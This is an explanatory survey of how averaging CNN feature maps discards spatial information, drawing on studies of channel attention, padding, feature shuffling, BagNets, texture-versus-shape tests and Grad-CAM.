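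F(h, w) = Σ_i Σ_j x(i, j) cos(πh(i + ½)/H) cos(πw(j + ½)/W).

When h and w are both zero, every cosine equals 1, so F(0, 0) is the sum of the map's values, which is H × W times their mean. The mean is therefore the lowest-frequency of the map's H × W components, up to a constant factor, and averaging discards all the others.

The next horizontal component, F(0, 1), multiplies the four columns of a 4 by 4 map by about 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, then adds the results. It is 10.5 for the map with 2s on the left and −10.5 for its mirror image, although the two maps have the same histogram. It is zero for both the uniform map and the checkerboard, which only higher frequencies can tell apart.

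Qin and colleagues tested whether the other DCT components are useful in channel attention, a technique that rescales feature maps inside a network. The standard version, SENet, feeds the means of all the maps through a small network to get a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, then multiplies each map by its factor. The maps continue to the next layer with their spatial arrangement intact, so the means affect only the scaling. Their version, FcaNet, splits the channels into groups and computes a different DCT component for each group. Each channel still gets one number, but for most channels it is no longer the mean.

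The table gives the best FcaNet result in each case. Average precision is a score out of 100 for finding objects and drawing boxes around them.

| Task and network | No attention | Means (SENet) | DCT components (FcaNet) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 77.27 | 77.86 | 78.57 |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-152 | 79.39 | 79.84 | 80.13 |
| COCO average precision, ResNet-50 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 39.0 |
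| COCO average precision, ResNet-101 | 38.7 | 39.6 | 41.3 |

The network had the same number of weights as SENet and needed negligible extra computation. The gains were larger for finding objects than for classifying images, as expected if the new components supply information about location, though the two scores are on different scales. Qin and colleagues appear to have chosen the frequencies for the 78.57 percent result using the same images they tested the network on. Simply using the lowest frequencies did nearly as well, at 78.43 percent.

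In a separate experiment, all channels used the same component, with each of 49 tried in turn. The mean did best, at 76.69 percent, but every other component except the very highest came within about half a point. These close scores do not establish that almost any component is as informative as the mean, because the experiment does not show how much any single component helped. All 49 networks scored below the 77.27 percent that the ResNet-50 without attention reached in the main comparison, but the training schedules differed.

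Salman, Gauch and colleagues (2023), in *OrthoNets*, suspected that the frequencies hardly mattered. They replaced the cosine patterns with random ones, adjusted to be orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two patterns in a set cell by cell and adding up the products gives zero. With ResNet-50, the orthogonal patterns averaged 78.47 percent over four runs, close to FcaNet. Random patterns without the adjustment reached only 76.77 percent, worse than using means or no attention at all.

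Salman and colleagues propose that the gain comes from the variety of the measurements, not from anything special about cosine waves. CNNs contain many channels with nearly identical maps, whose means are also nearly identical, so a second mean adds almost nothing. Weighting each map with a different orthogonal pattern gives a different measurement for each. Whether or not this explanation is right, the patterns weight some positions more than others, so the networks benefited from spatial information that a mean lacks. But these networks were trained with the patterns from the start. A network trained with means may arrange its channels so that averaging loses less information.

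Averaging within blocks is a cruder way to keep the low frequencies. If we average each 2 by 2 block of the 4 by 4 map with 2s on the left, we get 2, 0 in both rows, and its mirror image gives 0, 2. *Wise-SrNet* found that learning a weight for each of the 49 positions in its 7 by 7 maps led to overfitting, so it first averages the maps down to 3 by 3 and then learns a weight for each remaining position.

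### Maximum, range and deviation

The developers of two explanation methods have compared simpler alternatives to the mean. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) looks for groups of images that produce similar activations in a layer. The method runs many images through a network, summarises every feature map in the layer, and clusters the images whose summaries are similar. A person then inspects the images in each cluster, called a "pattern", to guess what they have in common.

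They tried four summaries as well as the full maps. The maximum captures the peak strength of a feature, but one small, strong response can dominate it. The range also uses the minimum, which adds no information when it is zero, as it usually is after a ReLU. The mean captures the amount of a feature. The mean and standard deviation together also distinguish a strong response in a few places from a weak response in many, as with the map containing one 16 and the map containing sixteen 1s.

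An early layer of Inception V3, another CNN trained on ImageNet, shows the difference. Some of the photographs had an artificial white background, as in a product catalogue. Clustering by the maximum or the range grouped these with ordinary photographs that contained bright areas. Clustering by the mean produced three slightly different groups of white-background images, and adding the standard deviation put most of them in a single group. Bäuerle and colleagues judged that the mean found the most patterns and that the mean with the standard deviation separated them best.

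The full maps contain all the information in the summaries, but they produced fewer patterns, most of which the summaries also produced. Bäuerle and colleagues expected this because they regard location as a "confounding factor". Moving an animal to a different corner of an image changes the full map a lot but doesn't change what the animal is. Clustering also tends to get harder with more dimensions. Keeping more information therefore doesn't guarantee a better explanation, at least when the aim is to find what images share regardless of layout. The number of patterns is a weak measure of quality, though, because a method can produce more of them by splitting one concept into several.

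*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) also compares ways of reducing a feature map to one number. Concept whitening replaces one of a network's normalisation layers, which keep responses on a common scale, with a layer that lines up chosen channels with human concepts. After training, one channel should respond to aeroplanes, another to beds and another to people. Training and testing such a channel requires a single number for how strongly its map responds. The candidates were the mean, the maximum, the mean of the positive values only, and a "max-pool-mean", which takes the maximum within each small block and then averages the blocks. The table shows how well each number separated images with the concept from images without it, as an AUC, in an early and a late layer of ResNet-18.

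| Concept and layer | Mean | Maximum | Positive mean | Max-pool-mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroplane, layer 2 | 0.820 | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Bed, layer 2 | 0.687 | 0.589 | 0.614 | 0.692 |
| Person, layer 2 | 0.714 | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| Aeroplane, layer 16 | 0.981 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Bed, layer 16 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| Person, layer 16 | 0.918 | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.966 |

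In the late layer, the mean was the worst choice for all three concepts. Whole objects usually occupy only part of the image, so averaging dilutes them. The colours and textures of the early layer, such as the blue sky around an aeroplane, can fill the frame. In that layer, the mean beat the maximum for aeroplanes and beds, but not for people. Chen and colleagues chose the max-pool-mean because it did well in both layers.

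It is also the only one of the four that depends on arrangement. With 2 by 2 blocks, it is 1 for the map with 2s in the left half, because two of the four blocks are empty, and 2 for the checkerboard, because every block contains a 2. It therefore differs between clustered and scattered activity, but it is the same for a map and its mirror image.

The choice of summary also changed what people would conclude about a concept. In the early layer, the images that most activated the "bed" channel had warm colours when Chen and colleagues used the mean, and boundaries between colours when they used the maximum. However, the summary was part of the training objective, so each choice produced a somewhat different network, and the AUCs reflect the training as well as the summary.

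### Position can survive in the choice of channels

The unit that detected tomatoes can also detect position. Suppose channel A responds to cats and channel B responds near the left border, so that B = 1, 0 for every image. A cat on the left gives A = 1, 0 and a cat on the right gives A = 0, 1. The means of A and B are the same in both cases, but ReLU(A + B − 1) responds only to the cat on the left. The mean of this new channel therefore records the cat's position, which was previously encoded by which cell of A was active.

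A network can do this only if something marks the frame, as channel B does here. That marker usually comes from padding. Convolutional layers normally surround their input with zeros so that filters can also be centered on the border cells, and a filter can learn to respond to the change from image to zeros.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested how much information about position remains after GAP. They placed each small CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a 3 by 3, 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 grid on a black canvas and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. Their GAPNet has one final channel per cell and no layer after GAP, so the mean of the sixth channel is the score for the sixth cell. Their PermuteNet adds a linear layer after GAP, which receives the channel means in random order. They also trained both networks to classify the object in the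 photograph into one of ten classes. The table gives the accuracies in percent with zero padding.

| Grid | Location by chance | Location, GAPNet | Location, PermuteNet | Object, GAPNet | Object, PermuteNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 11.1 | 100 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0 | 100 | 37.8 | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0 | 100 | 21.4 | 82.1 | 69.9 |

GAPNet classified every location correctly. If shifting the photograph had only shifted the final maps, their means would have been the same for every cell, and GAPNet could have done no better than chance. A vector of spatial means can therefore contain position, contrary to a common assumption. The result does not show that ordinary classifiers encode position in their spatial means, because Islam and colleagues trained GAPNet to do so.

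Islam and colleagues also conclude that position depends on the order of the channels, whereas object identity largely does not. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because much of the difference between location and object accuracy on the larger grids may come from the number of possible answers. Shuffling the channels doesn't change their values, so PermuteNet can still use their total, for instance, which may be enough to distinguish a few answers but not many. On the 3 by 3 grid, with nine possible locations and ten possible objects, its accuracies were similar, at 78.8 percent for location and 73.6 percent for objects. Location accuracy fell sharply only when the number of locations rose to 25 and 49, while the number of objects stayed at ten. Even on the small grid, though, shuffling reduced location accuracy by 21 points and object accuracy by only 9.

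The padding did not have to be zeros. GAPNet was also perfect when the padding reflected the image or copied its outermost cells, and PermuteNet's results for location hardly changed. A likely reason is that every image has edges. How much of a response an edge cuts off or repeats depends on the object's distance from it, and a network trained to report location can learn to use that.

To see what networks contain without such pressure, Islam and colleagues froze two ResNet-18s, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and one trained for segmentation (labelling every pixel). They then trained only a linear readout of the final channels, followed by GAP. Because a linear readout gives the same result before or after averaging, this tests what the channel means contain. The test images were small pictures on black canvases, and the readout recovered the picture's location from both networks.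 It failed when the order of the channels was random. Ordinary training therefore leaves position in the means, although nobody could see it by reading a list of them. However, the test images were unlike the photographs on which the networks had trained, and a successful readout does not show that the network itself uses the position.

Islam and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of crops from the same image and penalised differences between the two crops' feature-map means. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this raised the share of images that kept the same predicted label after a shift of up to 8 pixels from 70.1 to 85.6 percent, without changing the accuracy. On ImageNet the share rose only from 89.5 to 90.2 percent. Position information in the means seems to affect classifiers trained on few examples more than those trained on large collections, though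 some of the gain may come from the extra crops.

In the other experiment, Islam and colleagues set channels to zero in a network that segments street scenes. To find channels that encode position, they compared each channel's mean for a scene and for its mirror image, and ranked the 2,048 channels by the size of the change. They scored the network from 0 to 100 by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Zeroing the top 100 channels lowered the score from 74.0 to 71.9, while zeroing 100 random channels lowered it to 73.4. With 500 channels zeroed, the score was 64.7 for the top-ranked channels and 70.5 for random ones.

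This does not quite establish that position was the reason, because strongly active channels will tend to change by larger amounts, and removing them would do more damage whatever they encode. Comparing left with right avoids most of this problem. Removing the ten channels that responded most specifically to pedestrians on the left lowered the score in the left half of the image by 0.6 points, whereas removing the ten for the right lowered that score by 0.08. But segmentation requires location, and this network makes its predictions from full maps, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers that work from means.

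### How much position padding adds

Padding can also alter a mean even when no channel specialises in position. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) identified it in *Mind the Pad* as the major source of spatial bias in feature maps. It can suppress responses so much that a detector misses small objects in the affected areas. The same object can then give a channel a lower mean in one part of the frame than in another, and someone comparing the two means might wrongly conclude that the feature itself was weaker.

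How much position information a trained network contains depends on how it is measured. One common test, PosENet, trains a small network to reconstruct a fixed pattern, such as a bright centre that fades outwards, from the full feature maps of a frozen CNN. Using this test, *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) found that randomly varying where the padding is placed left much less position information to extract. But *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) points out that a better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a stronger signal. In a VGG network, training had strengthened the pattern that padding creates, but PosENet did not detect the change.

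In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched three widely used classifiers for filters that detect the border. They compared each filter's responses along the four borders with its responses in the rest of the map. A filter counted if its border responses stood out even from the strongest or weakest ones inside, which excludes ordinary edge detectors. About 2 percent of filters qualified, including 81 in ResNet-50, and roughly three quarters of these responded to only one border. The count depends on an arbitrary threshold, and a slightly looser one raised ResNet-50's total to 193.

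Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then changed the padding of those 81 filters from zeros to reflections and left the rest of ResNet-50 unchanged. This stopped the filters they examined from detecting the border. The average probability of about 210 of the 1,000 classes shifted by more than 5 percent. The cheetah class became about 10 percent more probable, and the drum class about 9 percent less. Changing the padding of 81 other filters, chosen at random, affected only a few classes. ResNet-50's logits depend only on its final means, so the border signals must have reached those means.

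Among the 5,000 images whose logits changed most, a tenth of the test set, only 67 received a different label. All the other filters kept their zero padding, so the network may still have had some information about position, and the experiment may understate how much padding matters. It still suggests that in an ordinary classifier, the information about position that survives averaging has little influence on which label the network chooses.

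## Do trained networks rely on the arrangement that averaging removes?

A classifier's label may depend on how an object's parts fit together even if it barely depends on where the object lies in the frame. Researchers test for this by scrambling feature maps or images and measuring the loss of accuracy. The interpretation of that loss depends on when they scramble.

If scrambling the feature maps of a trained network ruins its accuracy, the network was using something the scrambling destroyed. If a network trained on scrambled maps from the start does well, the task does not require the spatial arrangement. An ordinary network may still have come to depend on the arrangement, because it was available throughout training. Training adjusts the filters to whatever reaches them, so a network trained without the arrangement can learn to use other evidence. Researchers can also leave the trained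 network unchanged and train a new classifier on its scrambled maps. This tests whether the remaining information is enough for the new classifier, but not whether it is enough for the network's own later layers.

### New classifiers on frozen maps

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and, without altering the network, fitted linear classifiers to the feature maps of each convolutional layer. They trained the classifiers on about 5,000 photographs to identify which of 20 kinds of object each photograph contained.

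They then altered the maps in two ways and fitted new classifiers. One alteration kept only the maximum of each map. The other permuted the positions differently for each image but applied the same permutation to every channel, so responses from the same cell stayed together. The table gives the mean average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

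| Layer | Full maps | Positions shuffled | Maximum only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

At conv-5, the last convolutional layer, the score fell by only 3 points with the maxima and 6 points with the shuffled maps. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that location "matters little for image classification".

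The last column uses each map's maximum rather than its mean, so it does not directly test averaging. The shuffled maps in the middle column come closer. Shuffling makes every position equally likely to hold any of a map's responses, so with unlimited training images the best linear classifier would give every position in a map the same weight, which would make it a classifier of channel means. A classifier trained on 5,000 images can only approximate those equal weights, so one that received the means directly might well score higher than the one in the middle column.

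At conv-3 and conv-4, the maxima outperformed the full maps, even though the full maps contain every maximum. This is probably because a linear classifier on full maps must learn a separate weight for every position, and an object can appear anywhere. At conv-5, for example, the full maps supply 9,216 numbers per photograph and the maxima supply 256. So these scores measure how easily a simple classifier can use the information, not how much information is present. More training images should help the full maps, but on ImageNet at conv-5 they were still only slightly more accurate, at 43.2 percent against 41.5 percent for the maxima.

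The loss was far larger in object detection. The detection system proposed many boxes, ran the network on the contents of each and scored the result. Keeping only the maxima at conv-5 lowered the system's detection score from 47.6 to 25.4. A box around a whole dog and a box that cuts off its legs can produce similar maxima, so it is hard to choose the better one. When Agrawal and colleagues instead replaced every positive response with a 1 and kept its position, the detection score fell by only 2 points. Detection therefore depended much more on where the channels responded than on how strongly they did.

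### Shuffling inside the network

A new classifier can adapt to altered maps, but a network's own later layers cannot without retraining. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, tested networks with and without that chance to adapt. Their main example was VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They randomly permuted the positions in every feature map before each of the last four layers (about 30 percent of the total), with a different permutation for each channel and new permutations on each run. For comparison, they permuted the order of the channels and left the positions alone. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

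| Shuffled in training | Shuffled in testing | Positions | Channel order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 74.10 | 74.10 |
| Yes | Yes | 74.07 | 67.56 |
| Yes | No | 73.74 | 67.80 |
| No | Yes | 23.49 | 1.04 |

A VGG-16 trained with shuffled positions was as accurate as an ordinary one, so classifying CIFAR-100 images doesn't require spatial arrangement in the shuffled layers. But when Fan and colleagues shuffled positions in the ordinary network after training, its accuracy fell to 23.49 percent, slightly below the 25.61 percent of a network with one hidden layer. The ordinary network therefore relied on arrangement, even though it could have learned to classify the images without it.

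Shuffling each channel independently disrupts more than layout. It also separates responses that belonged to the same cell, such as the tomato's redness and roundness, which Agrawal and colleagues kept together by moving whole cells. The shuffle also gives the later filters inputs unlike any in training. Neighbouring cells normally have overlapping receptive fields and so tend to have similar responses, but after a shuffle a strong response can be surrounded by zeros. Each of the four shuffles adds to the damage. The fall to 23.49 percent therefore overstates how much the network relies on layout alone. Fan and colleagues did not report a test that moved whole cells in an ordinary network, which would at least have kept each cell's responses together.

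Training with shuffled maps pushes a network towards working from channel means, which helps explain why the retrained network succeeds. A filter applied to a shuffled map adds up random draws from the map's values, so its result before the ReLU varies around a number that depends only on the channel means. Fan and colleagues also trained networks to use means directly, by averaging the maps at an intermediate layer and replacing all the later convolutional layers with fully connected ones, which received only the means. On a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, such a VGG-16 reached 46.05 percent accuracy, compared with 46.59 percent for the original. A network can therefore classify well from the means of intermediate maps if it trains with them. This does not justify averaging the intermediate maps of an ordinary network to explain it, because its later layers learned to work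 with full maps.

Accuracy was lower when the shuffling began at an earlier layer. VGG-16 reached 71.44 percent on CIFAR-100 with its last seven layers shuffled in training and testing, but only 57.05 percent with its last ten shuffled. ResNet-50 lost 2.48 points on CIFAR-100 when Fan and colleagues shuffled about half of its layers, but its final maps in this experiment were only 4 by 4, so there was little arrangement in the last layers to remove.

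On full-size ImageNet photographs, the experiments covered much less of each network.

| Network | Part altered | Original | Positions shuffled | Means only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | Last 8 percent | 72.96 | 73.51 | 72.55 |
| ResNet-50 | Last 6 percent | 75.47 | 74.68 | 74.57 |
| ResNet-152 | Last 2 percent (shuffled) or 10 percent (means) | 77.66 | 76.64 | 76.93 |

For VGG-16, 8 percent is one convolutional layer. For ResNet-50, 6 percent is one of 16 blocks of layers, and the network averages its maps immediately after that block anyway. The ResNet-152 result is the most informative. Fan and colleagues averaged that network's 14 by 14 maps and gave only the means to the layers that replaced the last 10 percent, and it lost less than a point. They selected the best-performing altered models for this comparison. The broader claim that networks hardly need spatial arrangement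 in their last 30 percent of layers is based on images 32 pixels wide.

Fan and colleagues also trained two object detectors built on ResNet-50, shuffling positions before the last ResNet layer in one of them. The score was 50 without shuffling and 34 with it. The share of predictions with the right class but a badly placed box doubled from 14.2 to 28.4 percent, while the share with the right class, regardless of box placement, stayed at about 73 percent. The shuffled detector still placed many boxes correctly, especially around large objects. It may have learned to encode position in the choice of channels, which shuffling positions does not affect.

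### Recognition from small patches

One can also build a network that cannot use large-scale arrangement. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. In the resulting BagNets, each cell of the final grid depends on a patch of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. A linear head scores every patch for every class, and the network averages the scores, so it can use the arrangement inside a patch but not how the patches are arranged.

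With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's top five on 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet's. The highest-scoring patches show that BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera.

BagNets show how well a network can classify ImageNet without using the arrangement of image patches, but they don't show whether an ordinary ResNet-50 uses it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top prediction of the 33-pixel BagNet is right on 61.3 percent of ImageNet photographs, while Fan and colleagues measured 75.5 percent for a standard ResNet-50. Some of that gap may come from features larger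 than 33 pixels, and some from the way parts fit together.

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks by covering patches of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. If a network only adds up local evidence, the changes in a class's logit from covering each patch alone must add up to the change from covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so their response to a wheel may depend more on whether there is a bicycle frame beside it.

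### What texture statistics preserve

Researchers have also summarised feature maps with averages and then synthesised images from the summaries, which makes the loss visible. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an image through VGG-19 and computed a table called the Gram matrix for several layers. If F_i(p) is the response of channel i at position p, the entry for channels i and j is

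G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p).

Each entry is large when two channels respond strongly in the same cells. It equals, up to a constant, the spatial mean of their product, which is the quantity that distinguished the tomato from the red wall and the white ball. The table therefore records which features occur together, but not where.

Gatys and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of the original. For pebbles and similar textures, the result looked almost identical to the source. For an ordinary photograph, it contained recognisable fragments scattered over the frame. Matching more layers produced larger fragments, because cells in later layers have larger receptive fields. A little information about position still survived. A yellow box in the lower left corner of one source image reappeared in the same corner of the synthesised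 images, and Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that respond along the image border, possibly because of the padding.

Their full description used about 852,000 numbers per image. Matching only the means of the feature maps in five layers, or 1,024 numbers, still produced "interesting textures". Means can thus capture much of an image's appearance while barely constraining its composition.

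Discarding the spatial arrangement of features hardly affected classification. A linear classifier trained on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer had a top-five accuracy of 87.7 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the whole network. But this matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries, while the layer has only 512 channel means. The result therefore supports discarding the arrangement, although it doesn't show that the channel means alone are enough.

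The classifier was also new, so its success doesn't show how VGG's own later layers would respond. Brendel and Bethge tested this by giving an ordinary VGG-16 texturised versions of ImageNet photographs, which keep local fragments but break up the overall layout. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people found many of the images hard to recognise. This is stronger evidence than shuffling the feature maps, because the fragments still look natural and the responses within each one stay together. It suggests that VGG-16 makes little use of the overall layout, though it may still use the arrangement inside the fragments. The result may not extend to newer CNNs, since this method of making textures does not work with ResNet or DenseNet, for reasons nobody fully understands.

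### Shape, texture and the arrangement of parts

In the best-known experiment on whether CNNs recognise objects by texture or by shape, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made hybrid images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. According to a summary by Doshi and colleagues, ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture in 70 to 80 percent of cases, whereas people choose the shape about 95 percent of the time.

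Averaging removes the relations between cells, such as the position of the ears relative to the tail, but it keeps some information about shape. A single cell can detect the outline of an ear, and its response counts towards the mean. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They concluded that CNNs trained on objects encode short pieces of edge and the relations between them, but are not sensitive to how the pieces fit together as a whole.

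*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the hybrid images because the texture fills the background as well as the object. The texture supplies evidence in many more cells than the outline does, which gives it an advantage in any network that adds up evidence over space. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting photographs into a grid of square tiles and shuffling the tiles, and suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail while preserving edges. The test used easy photographs from 16 broad categories. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

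| Viewer | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP (a ViT trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. In the first column, most networks lost less than a tenth of their accuracy when nine large tiles were shuffled, which suggests that they rely little on large-scale layout.

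The steep fall with 36 tiles is harder to interpret. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so fewer than 2 percent of 33-pixel patches fit inside a single tile. Even a BagNet, which by design cannot use the arrangement of its patches, would have a seam between tiles running through almost every patch. The shuffle therefore both damages and moves local features, so the 27.6 percent does not measure only reliance on arrangement. Burgert and colleagues also warn that the tiles create artificial blocks, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which may have prepared the networks for the test.

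Doshi and colleagues avoided the broken seams by using an image generator to make sets of 16 tiles that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so it cannot succeed by relying on the tiles alone. The test had 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, and guessing would get about one pair right.

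The 33-pixel BagNet got 4 pairs right and ResNet-50 got 12. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs got 17. DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, got 44, and SigLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, got 56, which is close to human performance. Success on this test is good evidence that a model uses the arrangement of parts. Failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background and a network trained on photographs may not recognise the style. SigLIP's training images probably included more paintings than ImageNet does.

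The networks' internal representations make the weak result for ResNet-50 more convincing. In its final layer, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles were more alike than those of two wolves made from different tiles, as one would expect from a network that mostly collects local evidence. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer that scored high on the test, the two wolves were more alike. Doshi and colleagues also found that training on images with altered textures made networks favour shape in the hybrid images but hardly helped with the rearranged tiles, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning how parts fit together.

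*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives more evidence that recent models encode shape. The study trained linear classifiers to tell, from the activations at a single patch, whether the patch belonged to the foreground object or the background. It then replaced the textures of both with random ones. In several of the 25 transformers tested, the classifiers were as accurate as before. Since the random texture within a patch could not show whether it belonged to the object, the activations must have reflected the outline around it. These networks had encoded arrangement in the activations at individual patches, where it can survive averaging. However, the study tested no CNNs, and the classifiers' accuracy does not prove that the models use the outline for recognition.

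### Differences between layers

The effect of shuffling depends strongly on the layer. In another experiment on CIFAR-100, Fan and colleagues trained networks with positions shuffled only within blocks of a chosen size, at a single layer. Block size hardly affected accuracy when that layer was near the end of the network, but accuracy fell rapidly as the blocks grew when it was near the beginning. The layers that follow an early layer still need information about which edges are neighbours to detect an eye or a wheel.

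Other studies seem to disagree about where arrangement matters most. Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, changed either the objects in a scene or their layout and compared the resulting activations in AlexNet, two ResNets and a DenseNet. Layout changes had a greater effect in early layers, and object changes had a greater effect in later ones. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, used patterns made of letters and found that sensitivity to how the parts were arranged emerged in later layers.

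These results are compatible if the studies measured different things. Moving an object moves the responses in an early feature map, so the map changes a great deal even though no channel represents the layout. A later channel may respond only to a certain arrangement of parts, just as the tomato unit responded only to red and round together. Its mean then still indicates whether that arrangement is present.

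Doshi and colleagues traced this conversion to the middle layers of DINOv2. They restricted one layer at a time so that each patch could exchange information only with patches at most one or two steps away. This sharply reduced the model's ability to recognise the rearranged animals when applied to a middle layer, but did much less harm in early and late layers. Blocking only the nearby patches made little difference. Transformers exchange information over long distances more easily than CNNs do, so the middle layers of a CNN may play a smaller part.

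Averaging is therefore riskier for an explainer in early and middle layers, where later filters still combine neighbouring responses, than near the end of a classifier. It is uncertain how much an ordinary CNN would lose at a given layer, because most of the results suggesting little loss come from networks or classifiers that could adapt to the missing arrangement.

### Differences between tasks

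How much a network relies on arrangement also depends on what it learned to do. Telling faces apart is a demanding case, since nearly all faces have the same parts in the same order. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women. Some edits changed the distance between the eyes or between the nose and mouth. Others replaced the eyes or mouth with someone else's. In two CNNs trained to identify people, changing the spacing altered the final representation more than replacing features did.

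The researchers had judged the size of the edits by eye, so the changes of spacing may have been larger than the feature swaps. When they compared the raw pixels, the changes of spacing did alter them somewhat more, but the networks amplified this difference while leaving the effect of the swapped features about the same. The networks therefore represented spacing as well as features. This does not rule out averaging in their last layers, because a channel in a late layer may already respond to a particular spacing.

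Some tasks depend much less on spatial arrangement than object recognition does. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), networks identified which of several large collections an image came from with 82 percent accuracy, and did almost as well when the image's 16-pixel patches were shuffled. Shuffling individual pixels lowered accuracy to 52.2 percent, so the networks needed local structure but hardly any layout. Burgert and colleagues similarly found that shuffling tiles harmed ResNet-50s trained on aerial or medical images less than those trained on everyday photographs. In aerial images, classes such as fields and residential areas look much the same when their tiles are reordered.

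Spatial arrangement can even hinder a network. *Improving Convolutional Neural Networks for Cosmological Fields with Random Permutation* (2024) studies maps of the universe in which noise can outweigh the signal at large scales. Its network shuffles the positions in its 8 by 8 feature maps, separately for each of 128 channels, so that training concentrates on smaller structures. How well this works depends on where in the network the shuffle happens.

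Further training can also make the same architecture sensitive to arrangement in new ways. Doshi (2025) studied how people join aligned pieces of edge into a long contour, and found that standard CNNs trained to recognise objects did not do this but could learn to after fine-tuning. Good results with averaged maps on ImageNet therefore don't justify averaging the maps of a network with the same design trained to find objects, identify faces or trace contours.

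## What happens when a heatmap method averages gradients?

Grad-CAM, a popular extension of class activation mapping, takes its channel weights from gradients instead of a linear head, so it also works for earlier layers and for networks with different final layers. But it averages those gradients over space, so each channel gets a single importance weight that applies at every position. The feature maps keep their spatial layout, so the resulting heatmap still appears to show where the evidence was.

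### How Grad-CAM works

The gradient of a class score with respect to a response is the rate at which the score changes when that response rises slightly and the other responses in the layer stay the same. If the gradient is 2, raising the response by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2. One backward pass through the network, as used in training, gives the gradient g_c(p) for every channel c and position p.

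Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average each channel's gradients over the N positions of the grid:

a_c = (1/N) Σ_p g_c(p).

They then weight the feature maps by these averages, so that position p gets the value

G(p) = Σ_c a_c f_c(p).

Finally, they set negative values to zero, since those places probably support other classes, and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

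Grad-CAM needs no retraining, which was its main advantage over CAM. On VGG-16, the two methods located objects about equally well, with top-five localisation errors of 46.4 percent for Grad-CAM and 45.1 percent for CAM. But CAM required new final layers, which raised the network's classification error from 30.4 to 33.4 percent. Grad-CAM also works on networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

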